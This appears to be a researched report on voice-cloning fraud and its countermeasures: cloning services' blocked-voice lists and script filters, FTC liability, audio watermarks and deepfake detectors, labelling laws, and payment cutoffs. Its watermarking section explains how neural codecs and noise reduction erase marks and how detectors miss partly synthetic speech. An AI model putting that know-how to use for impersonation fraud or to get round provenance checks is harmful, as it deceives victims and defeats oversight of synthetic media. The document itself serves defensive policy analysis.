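ElevenLabs compares each uploaded sample with a list of "no-go voices", which includes public officials, political candidates and celebrities. It updates the list as elections approach. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* adds that a user who breaks the rules may get a warning or lose the voice or the account. Fake celebrity adverts would be harder to make if every service had such a list, but such a list would probably not have included the lawyer whom the Fideuram fraudsters impersonated.

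Software can also screen for scripts typical of fraud. ElevenLabs says its systems can block some content before generating it, and may classify the rest afterwards to help human reviewers. Speechify apparently did neither in the tests behind the Consumer Federation of America's complaint. The testers used scripts from known scams, including one in which a grandchild has crashed a car and needs $5,000 wired for bail, and one in which a boss wants an employee to buy gift cards. Speechify generated all of them in both ready-made and cloned voices. The bail script is easy to recognise as fraud, so a filter that misses it is unlikely to catch subtler scripts.

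Many scripts useful to fraudsters are much harder to recognise. The voice on Del Mastro's phone only sobbed and apologised, while a man made the demands. A script for a cloned lawyer's voice might only confirm that a payment is in order, as a real lawyer would. Voice conversion has no script to check in advance, so the service would have to transcribe and assess the customer's speech during the call.

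Fraud is also a small share of what customers do. Suppose that a service turns a million scripts into speech each day, and 100 of them are fraudulent. A filter that catches 80% of the fraudulent scripts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would flag 80 fraudulent scripts and about 5,000 legitimate ones. Blocking them all would anger many legitimate customers, such as novelists and scriptwriters. The service could narrow the list by also looking at the account. For instance, it could review a script about bail only if the customer signed up that morning and has just cloned a voice.

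Unusual volume might also expose a scam centre that generates the same message with thousands of different names, although a school or clinic may do the same to send reminders. Checking volume can miss fraud, because a family emergency fraud needs only one clip and an organised group can spread its work over many accounts.

Neither the blocked list nor a consent check prevents the misuse of stock voices, because these voices copy nobody. ElevenLabs offers thousands of them. Hassan's letter points to a category of "flirty" voices on the company's website, which could suit a romance fraudster. To detect this kind of fraud, the service can examine only the words and the account. Affectionate messages to a lonely widower look much like dialogue from a romance novel until someone asks for money, and the fraudster can make that request by text instead of in the generated audio.

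A voice cloning service may be able to recognise audio it generated. ElevenLabs has offered a free classifier for this since 2023, and says its systems are designed to trace audio back to the account that created it. These tools could help an investigator who has a recording, but they do not stop the fraud during the call. If the classifier finds no match, another company's tool could still have generated the voice.

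ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, also applies to software that customers run offline or on their own machines under a written agreement. The company knows who these customers are but may have no way to see what they generate.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Hassan's letters to the four cloning companies are a good guide to what outsiders would need to know. ElevenLabs has answered some of her questions in general terms on its website, mostly without numbers:

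| What Hassan asked | What ElevenLabs has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it detects scam phrases, and how often it tests and updates the list | Automated systems look for scams and fraud | How many they catch or miss |
| How many users it has banned for scams, and how it keeps them out | It bans persistent or serious offenders | The number of bans, and how many users return |
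| When it reports users to the police | It refers criminal activity to them | How many cases, and what came of them |
| How many attempts at non-consensual cloning it caught before and after the clone existed | It screens uploads and also monitors use | Both numbers |
| What share of attempts to clone blocked voices it stops | The kinds of people on the list | The number of attempts and the success rate |
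| Whether users must explain why they want to clone a voice | Government bodies need prior approval, and other risky uses may | Whether ordinary customers ever have to explain |

In a statement to Axios, ElevenLabs described its safeguards as comprehensive and mentioned blocked celebrity voices and both automated and human review. According to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), the other three companies did not immediately respond, and nobody had accused any of the four of wrongdoing. No detailed replies, or reports based on them, appear to be public. The letters are part of a wider inquiry by Hassan that also covers federal agencies, satellite internet providers and dating platforms, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). She belongs to the committee's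 minority party, which limits her power to make a company answer.

ElevenLabs' *Safety* states that the company vets customers when they sign up but does not explain how. It acknowledges that the company's safeguards sometimes block good users and miss bad ones, but gives no error rates. The content moderation reports required by EU law may provide more detail. ElevenLabs' *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* says that the company publishes these reports, though the page itself has no figures.

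The success rate that Hassan requested could overstate a company's performance, because a company can't count the attempts it misses. If it stops 990 attempts to clone blocked voices and later discovers ten that got through, it could report a success rate of 99%. But if another 1,000 got through unnoticed, the real rate is just under 50%. The company would do better to hire testers to make a known number of attempts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran this kind of test with eight politicians' voices in 2024.

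Other AI companies publish more. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, and that 42,000 of 398,000 appeals succeeded. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so the total doesn't show how much fraud there was. The almost eightfold rise from the 1.45 million bans reported for the previous six months could reflect better detection, more abuse, or the same people repeatedly opening new accounts.

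The appeals give a rough idea of the harm to legitimate users. About 11% succeeded. If the same share of all bans were wrong, Anthropic would have shut out about 1.2 million people by mistake. The true number is probably much lower, because innocent people are more likely to appeal, but it could well be higher than 42,000, since some people go elsewhere instead of appealing.

Anthropic's child safety figures would be a better model for a cloning service, because they separate reports by how the company found the material. Of 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from matching files against known images and 2,018 from software that recognises new ones. A cloning service could publish how many attempts it caught through its list of blocked voices and how many through its checks on scripts. If nearly all the attempts it caught were to clone celebrities, that would suggest the service gave private individuals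 little protection.

### Whether suppliers are liable for their customers' fraud

In the United States, a case against a careless cloning service would probably rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. The complaint about Speechify argues that opening accounts without an identity check is also unfair, because victims then can't find out who caused the harm.

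A company can also violate Section 5 by giving others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. In September 2024 the FTC used this theory against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. Under his leadership, the FTC's *Rytr Order* set the case aside in December 2025 with Rytr's consent.

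Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* explains that the FTC's original complaint against Rytr met none of the traditional tests for this kind of liability. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had made deceptive statements, that its tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know customers were using it to deceive.

A cloning service is unlikely to count as inherently deceptive, since narrators and patients use it too. Unless the service had made deceptive statements of its own, a case would depend on what it knew. The FTC now seems to regard a neutral AI tool as no different from pencils and paper, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *No more Rytr's block*. The comparison does not fit a cloning service well because the service, unlike a pencil maker who never sees what customers write, turns every script into sound on its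 own computers.

The knowledge test could discourage monitoring. If a company's filter flags a customer's scripts as probable fraud and the company keeps serving him, it can hardly deny that it knew, whereas a company that never checks scripts can at least try to plead ignorance. The words "reason to know" reduce this advantage, but by how much depends on whether general warnings count. Speechify has had a critical audit, a letter from a senator and a complaint with sample scam scripts. These give it reason to know that fraudsters could use its product, but a court might want evidence that it should have suspected a particular customer.

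The FTC once planned to write this standard into a rule. Its impersonation rule, finalised in February 2024, covers people who pose as a government body or a business, but not those who pose as an individual, such as the victim's daughter. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC issues supplemental rulemaking to combat impersonation fraud* (2024) reports that the agency proposed at the same time to add the impersonation of individuals, and to make suppliers liable if they know or have reason to know that a customer will use their product for illegal impersonation.

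The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any cloning service over its customers' fraud, and the Rytr decision makes such a case less likely for now. Winters told the Senate that the government was handing out "corporate pardons". State attorneys general, who also received the complaint about Speechify, can enforce their own consumer protection laws and do not have to follow the FTC's view of Section 5.

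Congress could settle the question, but the best-known bill, the NO FAKES Act, addresses it indirectly. The bill would make companies liable for producing unauthorised replicas of a person, MarketBeat reported in May 2025. A service facing such claims would have good reason to find out which customer was responsible.

Legal risk may already limit where companies offer voice cloning. xAI offers custom voices only in the United States, and excludes Illinois. The company doesn't give a reason, but Illinois has a biometric privacy law that lets people sue over the misuse of their voiceprints. If xAI excludes the state because of that law, the law has kept one cloning tool from legitimate users in Illinois as well as fraudsters.

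## Watermarking and detecting synthetic speech

Even with a victim's recording of the call, investigators cannot use a cloning service's customer records until they know which service made the voice. A watermark, an inaudible signal that the service places in its audio, can help them identify the source. A detector classifies speech as synthetic or real from the sound alone, without a watermark. Either could in principle also warn the victim during the call, but this is much harder.

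### How a watermark works

Most audio watermarks rely on two neural networks that their developers train together. O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow*, describe the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. An embedder takes finished speech and adds a pattern too faint to hear. The pattern usually encodes a short message, often of 10 or 16 bits (ones and zeros).
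2. A detection network examines a recording and returns a score, such as the share of the message that it recovers correctly.
3. The operator compares the score with a threshold. Unmarked audio sometimes scores well by chance, so the operator first tries the network on recordings known to be unmarked and chooses a threshold that only a small share of them, say 1%, exceed.

A watermark detector's false-alarm rate is the share of unmarked audio it wrongly flags as marked. Raising the detection threshold lowers this rate but makes the detector miss more marked audio, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

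A company can also add the mark while it generates the speech. Many speech models produce tokens, codes from a fixed vocabulary that each describe a fraction of a second of sound. Milis, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Tokens*, explain the basic method. A secret key puts some of the vocabulary on a "green" list, and the software nudges the model towards green tokens. Anyone with the key can later turn the recording back into tokens and count the green ones:

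**score = (green tokens found − γN) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)N)**

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, so *γN* is the number of green tokens expected by chance. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and an eight-second clip contains 400 tokens. About 100 should be green by chance, so if 132 are, the score is 3.7, well above the 2.33 that unmarked speech exceeds only 1% of the time. A two-second clip with the same proportion, 33 out of 100, scores 1.85 and passes as unmarked. This matters for calls like the one to Deborah Del Mastro, in which her daughter's supposed voice played for only a moment.

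A watermark added after generation works on audio from any model. One added during generation must be designed for a specific model, but it affects the speech itself, so it is more likely to survive software that reconstructs the audio. Its main difficulty is that converting a recording back into tokens never recovers exactly the tokens the model chose.

Synthetic audio can also be labelled with signed metadata. The tool attaches a note to the audio file that records what made it and when, and adds a cryptographic signature that no longer matches if anyone alters the note or the audio. This is more reliable than a watermark while the file stays intact. But a phone call transmits only sound, so if a fraudster plays a labelled clip into a call, the victim's phone receives the voice without the note.

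### How much processing a watermark survives

O'Reilly and colleagues tested five watermarks on 200 five-second clips, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. After MP3 compression, four of the watermarks were still detectable in every clip and the fifth in 64%. Two other common kinds of processing did far more damage: neural codecs that compress speech very heavily and then rebuild it, and noise reduction by neural networks, which cut detection to between 0% and 4% for every watermark.

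The paper concludes that heavy neural compression also reduced detection to near zero for all five watermarks, but its detailed results are slightly better. With the four codecs that compressed speech most, detection fell to 7% or less for four of the watermarks, but stayed at 37% to 44% for the fifth with three of those codecs. The compressed speech still sounded good, so an online platform that adopted such a codec could erase watermarks without anyone noticing.

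Several designs from 2026 do better. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) trained the networks in *CRAW* on speech that had already been through a neural codec. They tested the result on 2,620 clips with 22 kinds of processing and scored it by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed watermarks and false alarms. CRAW's lowest score was 0.826. None of the five older watermarks they tested scored above 0.252 with any neural codec.

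Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026) improved the green-list method in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*. When a codec replaces a token, the new token usually sounds similar. Their watermark, Redwing, therefore gives similar-sounding tokens similar values, so a replaced token still contributes to the score. After eight passes through a neural codec, they detected Redwing in 80.7% of a dialogue model's answers and the ordinary green-list mark in 8.3%. Redwing also worked with two text-to-speech models, with detection rates of 84.7% and 99.8%.

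Lee and colleagues also tested CRAW, and its mark was gone after four passes through the same codec. Chernin and Fetaya used other codecs and a milder test, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it does suggest that "robust" means robust only to whatever the developers thought to try. Redwing has weaknesses too. It performs poorly when a recording's timing changes, which hardly affects some of the older marks, and 72 of its 116 misses after eight passes were answers of four seconds or less. Lee and colleagues suggest that a company could use both kinds of mark together, although nobody has tested how they interact.

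*NeuMark* (2026) and *NeuMark-Native* (2026) present two more designs that survive neural codecs better by placing the mark in the compact code that the codecs preserve. Nearly all these results come from the watermarks' developers, and the tests of CRAW by Lee and colleagues come from a competitor.

False alarms can make a watermark look much better than it is. After the audio passed through one codec, the detector for AudioSeal, a widely used watermark from 2024, flagged 82.3% of marked answers but also 75.3% of unmarked ones. The design by Milis and colleagues flagged almost all of the dialogue model's unmarked answers at a setting that should have flagged 1%. Its developers confirmed this to Lee and colleagues. Buyers should therefore ask for false-alarm rates on unmarked speech that has been processed.

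### Following the mark to the victim's phone

A watermark can warn a victim only if the voice-cloning tool adds one, the watermark survives the call, and something on the call's route checks for it in time. Many fraudsters can avoid watermarking by running an open-weight model, which usually lets them leave the watermark out.

Ordinary call compression is probably not the main obstacle to detecting watermarks. A traditional phone line carries only sound below about 4 kHz. When O'Reilly and colleagues removed everything above that frequency, four of the five watermarks they tested remained detectable in every clip, though the fifth disappeared. The same four survived Opus, a codec common in internet calls. Chernin and Fetaya found that five of six watermarks scored at least 0.99 after the audio was reduced to a phone line's sampling rate. However, these tests made one change at a time, mostly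 to clean recordings. A real call may combine background noise, noise reduction and several conversions between networks.

The larger problem is that, based on public information, no phone company, handset maker or calling app seems to check for AI watermarks during calls. Most available detection software is meant for finished recordings. *CallShield* (2026) notes that AudioSeal works on one-second clips at twice the sampling rate of a phone line and cannot run live. Each company's watermark also needs its own detection software, and often a secret key, so a phone would have to run dozens of checks at once.

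CRAW also needs about 171 milliseconds to add the mark to each clip, most of it spent keeping the mark inaudible. That is unimportant for an audiobook, but it would more than double the delay of a system like Alania-2, which starts speaking in about a tenth of a second.

#### Marking the genuine caller instead

CallShield watermarks the speech of real callers, working in 40-millisecond pieces at the phone line's sampling rate. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by tying the watermark to the caller's facial movements. The caller's phone emits ultrasound and picks up the reflections from the moving mouth, jaw and cheeks, which an app turns into a faint watermark in the outgoing speech. The same app on the other phone checks whether the speech and the movements match, which they don't if a cloned voice is played into the phone.

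The researchers recorded 22 speakers on eight smartphones and then passed the marked speech through codecs used for calls:

| Codec | Marked speech accepted | Unmarked speech wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 19% |
| G.711, standard on traditional phone networks | 98% | 19% |
| Opus at 96 kilobits per second | 97% | 20% |
| Opus at 48 kilobits per second | 8% | 50% |
| Speex at 16 kilobits per second | 6% | 1% |

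In a separate test with other settings, the app accepted 93% of marked speech and only 1% of unmarked speech before any processing. The mark therefore suits a traditional line or a high-quality internet call but is useless at the lower Opus rate, where the app accepted unmarked speech more often than marked. This weakness is specific to the design rather than common to all watermarks, since four of O'Reilly and colleagues' five marks survived Opus at only 24 kilobits per second.

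The app also wrongly accepted 30% to 37% of fake speech when the researchers paired it with the mouth movements of another person saying the same sentence. They suggest fitting the check to individual speakers.

If an app marks genuine callers, fraudsters gain nothing by choosing a cloning tool without a watermark. But a missing mark is suspicious only if the real person would have used the app. Both phones need it, so if a random 30% of people installed it, it would cover only 9% of calls. A parent also couldn't safely ignore an unmarked call, because a child in real trouble might be using a stranger's phone. A company could more easily require the app for every call about a payment.

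### Detecting speech without a watermark

Detectors could catch clones from any tool, including open-weight models. Their main weakness is that they learn from examples, and new voice systems may not leave the traces that older ones did. *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking* (Yong, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors trained on a 2019 collection of real and fake speech. Three of the seven build on large models already trained on huge amounts of speech.

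The table gives equal error rates. A detector's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where the share of fake speech it misses equals the share of real speech it wrongly flags. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

| Test recordings | Three detectors built on large speech models | Four other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 2–3% | 5–11% |
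| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 1–2% | 17–23% |
| ASVspoof 2024, with newer fakes and more varied recordings | 19–22% | 36–41% |
| Fake-or-Real, partly re-recorded to resemble phone audio | 5–11% | 22–53% |
| In-the-Wild, from social media and other websites | 7–8% | 39–53% |

The best detectors remain useful on real recordings, while some others do no better than guessing. A detector retrained every month would presumably do better than any of these, which were trained on nothing newer than 2019. But a buyer can't infer that from a high score on an old test.

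Watermarks can also interfere with detectors. When Yong and colleagues added an inaudible watermark to the two 2021 collections, the error rates of all seven detectors rose to between 29% and 37%. The watermark had little effect on most detectors on the other three collections, perhaps because the variety of those recordings had already disrupted the subtle cues that detectors used on the cleaner ones. As more companies add watermarks, anyone who sells a detector should test it on watermarked speech, both real and fake.

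Detectors can also miss synthetic speech when it is mixed with real speech. Hao and colleagues tested three detectors on two-second clips. All three reliably rejected wholly synthetic speech, but they accepted 91% to 100% of the clips in which half the speech was real. A scam call might mix the two differently, with a human talking for minutes and a clone for seconds, but a detector that averaged its score over the whole call could easily miss the clone.

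#### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a phone company checks a million calls, of which 100 are frauds that use cloned voices. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the other calls. It will correctly flag 90 calls and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one warning in 100 will be right. People would soon learn to ignore such warnings.

These assumptions are generous. At 7.45%, the lowest error rate on the In-the-Wild recordings, the detector would catch about 93 of the frauds and wrongly flag about 74,000 calls. For half of its warnings to be right while it caught 90% of frauds, it could wrongly flag only about one genuine call in 11,000. The same arithmetic applies to a watermark check with a 1% false-alarm rate if it screens many legitimate callers. Legal synthetic voices, such as a clinic's reminder or the speech device of a patient who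 can no longer talk, would also carry watermarks, so even a correctly detected watermark could not identify a call as fraud.

A detector is much more useful when it checks only calls that already look risky, because fraud is more common among them. Suppose a large company's finance department checks only calls that request an urgent payment to a new account. If 20 of 1,000 such calls are frauds, the same detector correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags about ten. Staff could phone all 28 callers back on known numbers in a morning.

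### Labelling duties in the EU, China and California

Governments have begun to require marks on synthetic audio. The main laws differ in whom they cover and in how a listener learns that the audio is artificial:

| Law | Start date | Hidden mark | Notice to listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | 2 August 2026, but 2 December 2026 for the marking of output from systems already on the market | Required of companies that provide AI systems | Required of those who use AI to make a deepfake |
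| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Required in the file's metadata; watermarks encouraged | A spoken notice or a recognisable sound, with an exception for users who accept responsibility for labelling |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment postponed it from January | Required of providers with more than a million monthly users | Providers must offer users a visible or audible label |

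The EU has the most detailed guidance. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can meet the mandatory duties in Article 50. The code itself is voluntary. The European Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance, while companies that don't sign it have to convince national authorities that their own measures are adequate.

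*EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, explains what this means in practice. Where no single method is good enough, a provider must use at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. The provider must also offer a way to check for its marks, normally for free. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark checks work together, for example through a shared service or a readable "signpost" in the audio that indicates which check to use. Investigators would then not have to try each company's software in turn. Anyone who publishes an audio-only deepfake must include an audible disclaimer, but fraudsters will leave it out.

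The requirements are less strict than they may sound. According to Tech Policy Press, no benchmarks are widely accepted yet, so companies will initially rely on their own tests. A company could therefore choose a test that its watermark passes. The results for CRAW and AudioSeal show how much the choice of test can affect the outcome.

According to the European Commission's list, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers by 18 November 2026, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Resemble AI. ElevenLabs is not on the list. Of the ten cloning services that auditors tested for consent checks in 2024 and 2025, only Resemble AI appears under its own name. The others still have to mark their output if they serve customers in the EU, but they have not promised to follow this code.

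California's law is useful to investigators because it requires the hidden mark to identify the provider, the system, the time of creation and the particular piece of content, as far as technically feasible. However, its threshold of a million monthly users could exempt small cloning services, and a fraudster would need access to only one of them.

China relies more on online platforms, which must check files for hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. This could help with a fake advert, but not with a phone call. In all three places, the laws require those who make or distribute synthetic content to mark it, but none requires phone companies to check calls for marks.

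### Preventing fraud and tracing it afterwards

There appears to be no public case in which a watermark stopped a voice cloning fraud or helped convict an offender. The EU's marking duty is too recent to have produced one, but commercial services and open models had used watermarks for years before it. Successful checks might also go unreported, since companies and police rarely explain how they identified a recording.

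Prevention is most plausible for fake celebrity adverts, because the platform receives a complete file and has time to check it before anyone sees it. A genuine signature could also confirm that the celebrity's own company made an advert. In a phone call, the check has to work within seconds on whatever sound arrives, and the victim has to believe the warning.

Tracing a recording afterwards is easier because investigators can spend days on it, clean copies may exist, and a few false alarms do less harm when someone reviews each one. But false matches add up if investigators check for many watermarks. With 20 independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, an unmarked recording has an 18% chance of matching at least one. A shared signpost would reduce this risk by narrowing down which watermarks to check.

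Even a correct match may identify only the company whose service generated the clip, not the customer who used it. CRAW's ten-bit message has 1,024 possible values, far too few to give every customer of a large service a separate one. To identify the customer, the company would need a longer message or a record of what each customer generated. According to Freshfields, such records are optional under the EU's code, so a company could comply fully and still be unable to tell the police who made a clip.

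A match is also weak evidence on its own. Lee and colleagues warn against treating detection as proof of where speech came from. Detectors can raise false alarms, and someone with access to an embedder could add a synthetic-speech watermark to a genuine recording, perhaps to discredit it. Prosecutors would want account records, payments or messages that support the match.

Knowing which tool made a voice may also add little to an investigation. Phone records were enough to lead investigators of the fake Biden robocall to Steve Kramer. A watermark would have been more useful in the Fideuram case, where the public record doesn't identify the tool.

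Investigators may also need to know whose voice a clip copies, especially if a performer wants to sue. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, compared clones with a database of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. General-purpose software trained on English speech wrongly matched about half of the clones of people outside the database to an actor in it. It also missed 32% of one system's clones of actors in the database. Software trained on Japanese voice actors reduced the rate of wrong matches to between 1.5% and 10%, which is still high if each match leads to an accusation of copying a voice. Kato concludes that such comparisons can help people find suspected clones but should not trigger automatic enforcement.

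## Cutting off payment and hosting for fraud tools

A cloning service that doesn't check for consent or watermark its output still needs other companies to process its payments and host its website, and those companies can refuse to serve it.

### How a seller gets paid and stays online

A card payment on a website involves at least five parties: the customer, the customer's bank, a card network such as Visa, the seller's bank (the acquiring bank) and the seller (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., *Priceless*, 2012). Many sellers also use a payment processor, which handles the technical side and sometimes lets them use its own merchant account.

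The acquiring bank has the most reason to care who the seller is, because it must cover refunds if the seller disappears. When McCoy and colleagues wrote, an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of each sale in fees, while a high-risk seller might pay 10% or more. Banks and processors also commonly held back a tenth of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months. The card networks forbid sales that are illegal in the buyer's country. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2012), the acquiring bank must respond to a complaint by contesting it, stopping the sales or paying escalating fines.

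A seller with a phone app may depend on an app store for both downloads and payments. A website needs a domain registrar and a hosting company, but there are many of each. Some sellers hardly need a website, because they can advertise on the messaging app Telegram and take cryptocurrency, which involves no acquiring bank. Mainstream cloning services and criminal vendors therefore have very different weak points:

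| What the seller needs | Mainstream cloning service | Criminal vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Cards, sometimes through an app store | Cryptocurrency |
| Computers to run the model | Usually a cloud company's | Often the customer's own |
| A way to reach customers | Its own website, search engines, adverts | Telegram channels and criminal marketplaces |
| Likely effect of a cutoff | Loss of most revenue within days | Disruption until it opens a new channel or site |

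### The banks behind spam

The best evidence that payment can be a bottleneck comes from spam. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam emails over three months in 2010 for *Click Trajectories* (2011). They visited the sites, identified the registrars and hosting companies, and grouped shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software by the business behind them. They also placed more than 100 orders. The company that issued their cards told them which bank had received the money for 76 of these orders.

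Only 13 banks handled payments for the spam-advertised goods, and three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95% of the goods. Registrars were fairly concentrated too, and one had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar, whereas a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange.

This research mapped the suppliers but did not test what would happen if a bank refused to serve the sellers. In *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before and much spam didn't sell goods.

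McCoy and colleagues soon had a chance to test the idea. They tried to place 676 orders with 40 businesses over about two years, and 429 succeeded. From November 2011, companies whose products the sellers were copying began complaining to the card networks, and the researchers learned the dates of about 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days. The table gives the result of the researchers' next purchases from the same business after an account fell out of use:

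| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint about medicines (32 accounts) | Complaint about software (16 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers to new banks, which was expensive because the old bank could keep the money it had held back, in many cases more than $1 million. The evidence that complaints drove sellers out of business is weaker. Purchases from medicine sellers were no more likely to stop after a complaint, and the 38% for software represents only six accounts.

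For pirated software, the sellers' own messages are better evidence. One business told its advertisers in late November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum user wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade, and a week later someone reported that all the pirated software businesses had closed. That was an exaggeration, since at least two survived by dropping the complaining company's products. McCoy and colleagues attribute the campaign's success to persistence. The company went after every pirated software business and every new account, so banks had little reason to accept these sellers.

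Medicine sellers had more money and more ways to adapt. Some demanded identity documents from new customers to keep out investigators, though one advertiser said only about 10% of his orders then went through. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. According to McCoy (2016), rogue payment processors were sharing blacklists to block investigators' test purchases.

### How far the comparison holds for voice cloning

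The spam sellers needed thousands of people to pay them by card. A fraudster who uses a cloned voice is a customer of the cloning service and may need only one month's subscription. His income comes from victims, who usually pay him by means other than card, so closing the service's merchant account doesn't cut it off.

Card networks could still change how mainstream services behave, because most of those services' revenue presumably comes from honest customers who pay by card. If Visa and Mastercard accepted only cloning services with a proper consent check, a lax company would have to add the check or lose most of its income. The rule could also reach companies abroad that American regulators can't, as long as those companies wanted Western customers, which would help with the problem of the weakest supplier.

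Enforcement could be cheap. An investigator would buy a subscription, try to clone a voice without permission, and report the merchant account if the service allowed it. Consumer Reports' testers have already done everything but the last step. Finding a legal basis for the complaint would be harder. The spam complaints concerned counterfeits, and the brand owner could confirm that the seller had no licence. Selling a general cloning tool is legal, so the card networks would have to write a new rule.

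#### A subscription service for offenders

The attack service vDOS is a closer parallel than the spam shops, because it sold subscriptions to offenders. Its customers paid between $5 and $300 to launch distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood websites with traffic to knock them offline. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy analysed its leaked records in *Booted*. The records cover two years, 915,000 attacks and more than $597,000 in revenue.

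In 2015, researchers posed as customers of vDOS and similar services to find their PayPal accounts, and PayPal began closing them. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reports that revenue at vDOS fell from a peak of over $42,000 a month to just over $20,000. By August 2015, its monthly PayPal income had dropped by $12,458 from the average of the previous five months, while its Bitcoin income had risen by $6,360, replacing about half the loss. Most customers who had relied on PayPal never came back. The service tried other card processors, but income from them fell from $18,167 in September 2015 to $1,700 the following June.

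Attacks fell too, from almost 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. This drop is better evidence than a count of closed accounts, but it covers only one service. Some of the customers it lost may have gone to competitors, and there is no comparison with a similar service that kept PayPal.

Losing card payments would probably deter a smaller share of a voice tool's fraudulent customers than it did of vDOS's, and those deterred would be the least committed. People who want to knock an opponent out of an online game may not bother to learn how Bitcoin works, but someone who hopes to take thousands of dollars from a frightened parent has a much better reason to learn.

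### Civitai loses its card processor

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, tried to satisfy its payment processor by restricting how people could find and use its models of real people and by banning some kinds of adult content. This failed, and in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai told users they would soon be unable to buy credits or memberships by card. The processor withdrew a day early, without warning.

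Within days, Civitai banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited both payment pressure and new laws. In its announcement, quoted by 404 Media, the company called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The laws may have made the ban likely anyway, but they don't explain why Civitai rushed to complete it that week.

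Before the models disappeared, users downloaded many of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, despite its consent rule. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* counted more than 5,000. That is about 15% of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models Hawkins and colleagues had found on Civitai, though the two counts used different methods and some models may have gone elsewhere. Nobody appears to have measured how many people downloaded the copies. A model is harder to find after it leaves the largest site, so the ban may have reduced use more than supply.

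After losing card payments, Civitai continued to allow adult content on its original site and planned to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers. In October 2025, it announced a separate site that took cards and excluded adult material (Civitai, 2025). A cloning service under similar pressure could check consent for voices sold to customers who pay by card and skip the check for those who pay in cryptocurrency. This would inconvenience casual users, but a determined fraudster could still clone voices without consent.

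#### Lawful sellers who lose payments

Payment companies can also cut off people who have done nothing illegal. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes pressure on Itch.io, a site where independent developers sell games. It distinguishes that pressure from the action against Civitai, where some models were causing real harm.

Enforcement can also be inconsistent. The processor Stripe dropped WishTender, a gift-list site popular with sex workers, although the site banned nudity and adult words. 404 Media had earlier found Stripe processing payments for Civitai, despite Stripe's own policy against adult content. Ding and Suresh point out that Visa and Mastercard have handled payments for services that make sexual deepfakes.

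Incentives partly explain why banks and payment processors keep some bad merchants and drop some legitimate ones. A bank or processor risks fines and refunds if it keeps a bad merchant, but loses only the merchant's fees if it drops a small legitimate one. Dropping a large, profitable merchant costs more, so the bank or processor may wait until the publicity is bad. A small company that makes speech devices for patients could therefore be easier to drop than a large cloning service with more fraudsters among its customers.

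Even without a cutoff, banks might classify voice cloning as a high-risk business. At the rates that McCoy and colleagues reported, fees on a $20 monthly subscription would rise from about 40 cents to $2 or more. Most customers could afford that, but a free service for patients might not survive if banks held back a tenth of its donations for months.

### Vendors that don't need cards

Haotian AI sells face-swapping software, the video counterpart of voice conversion. In 404 Media's *'HELLO BOSS'* (2026), a reporter watches his own face appear on another person during a live Microsoft Teams call. The face swap ran on a gaming laptop. Haotian has a website but mainly promotes its desktop app on a public Telegram channel, according to AI News' *The Ultra-Realistic AI Face Swapping Platform Driving Romance Scams* (2025), which reproduces reporting by WIRED. The AI News article also reports that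 UN officials have identified more than ten face-swapping tools that criminals in Southeast Asia may be using.

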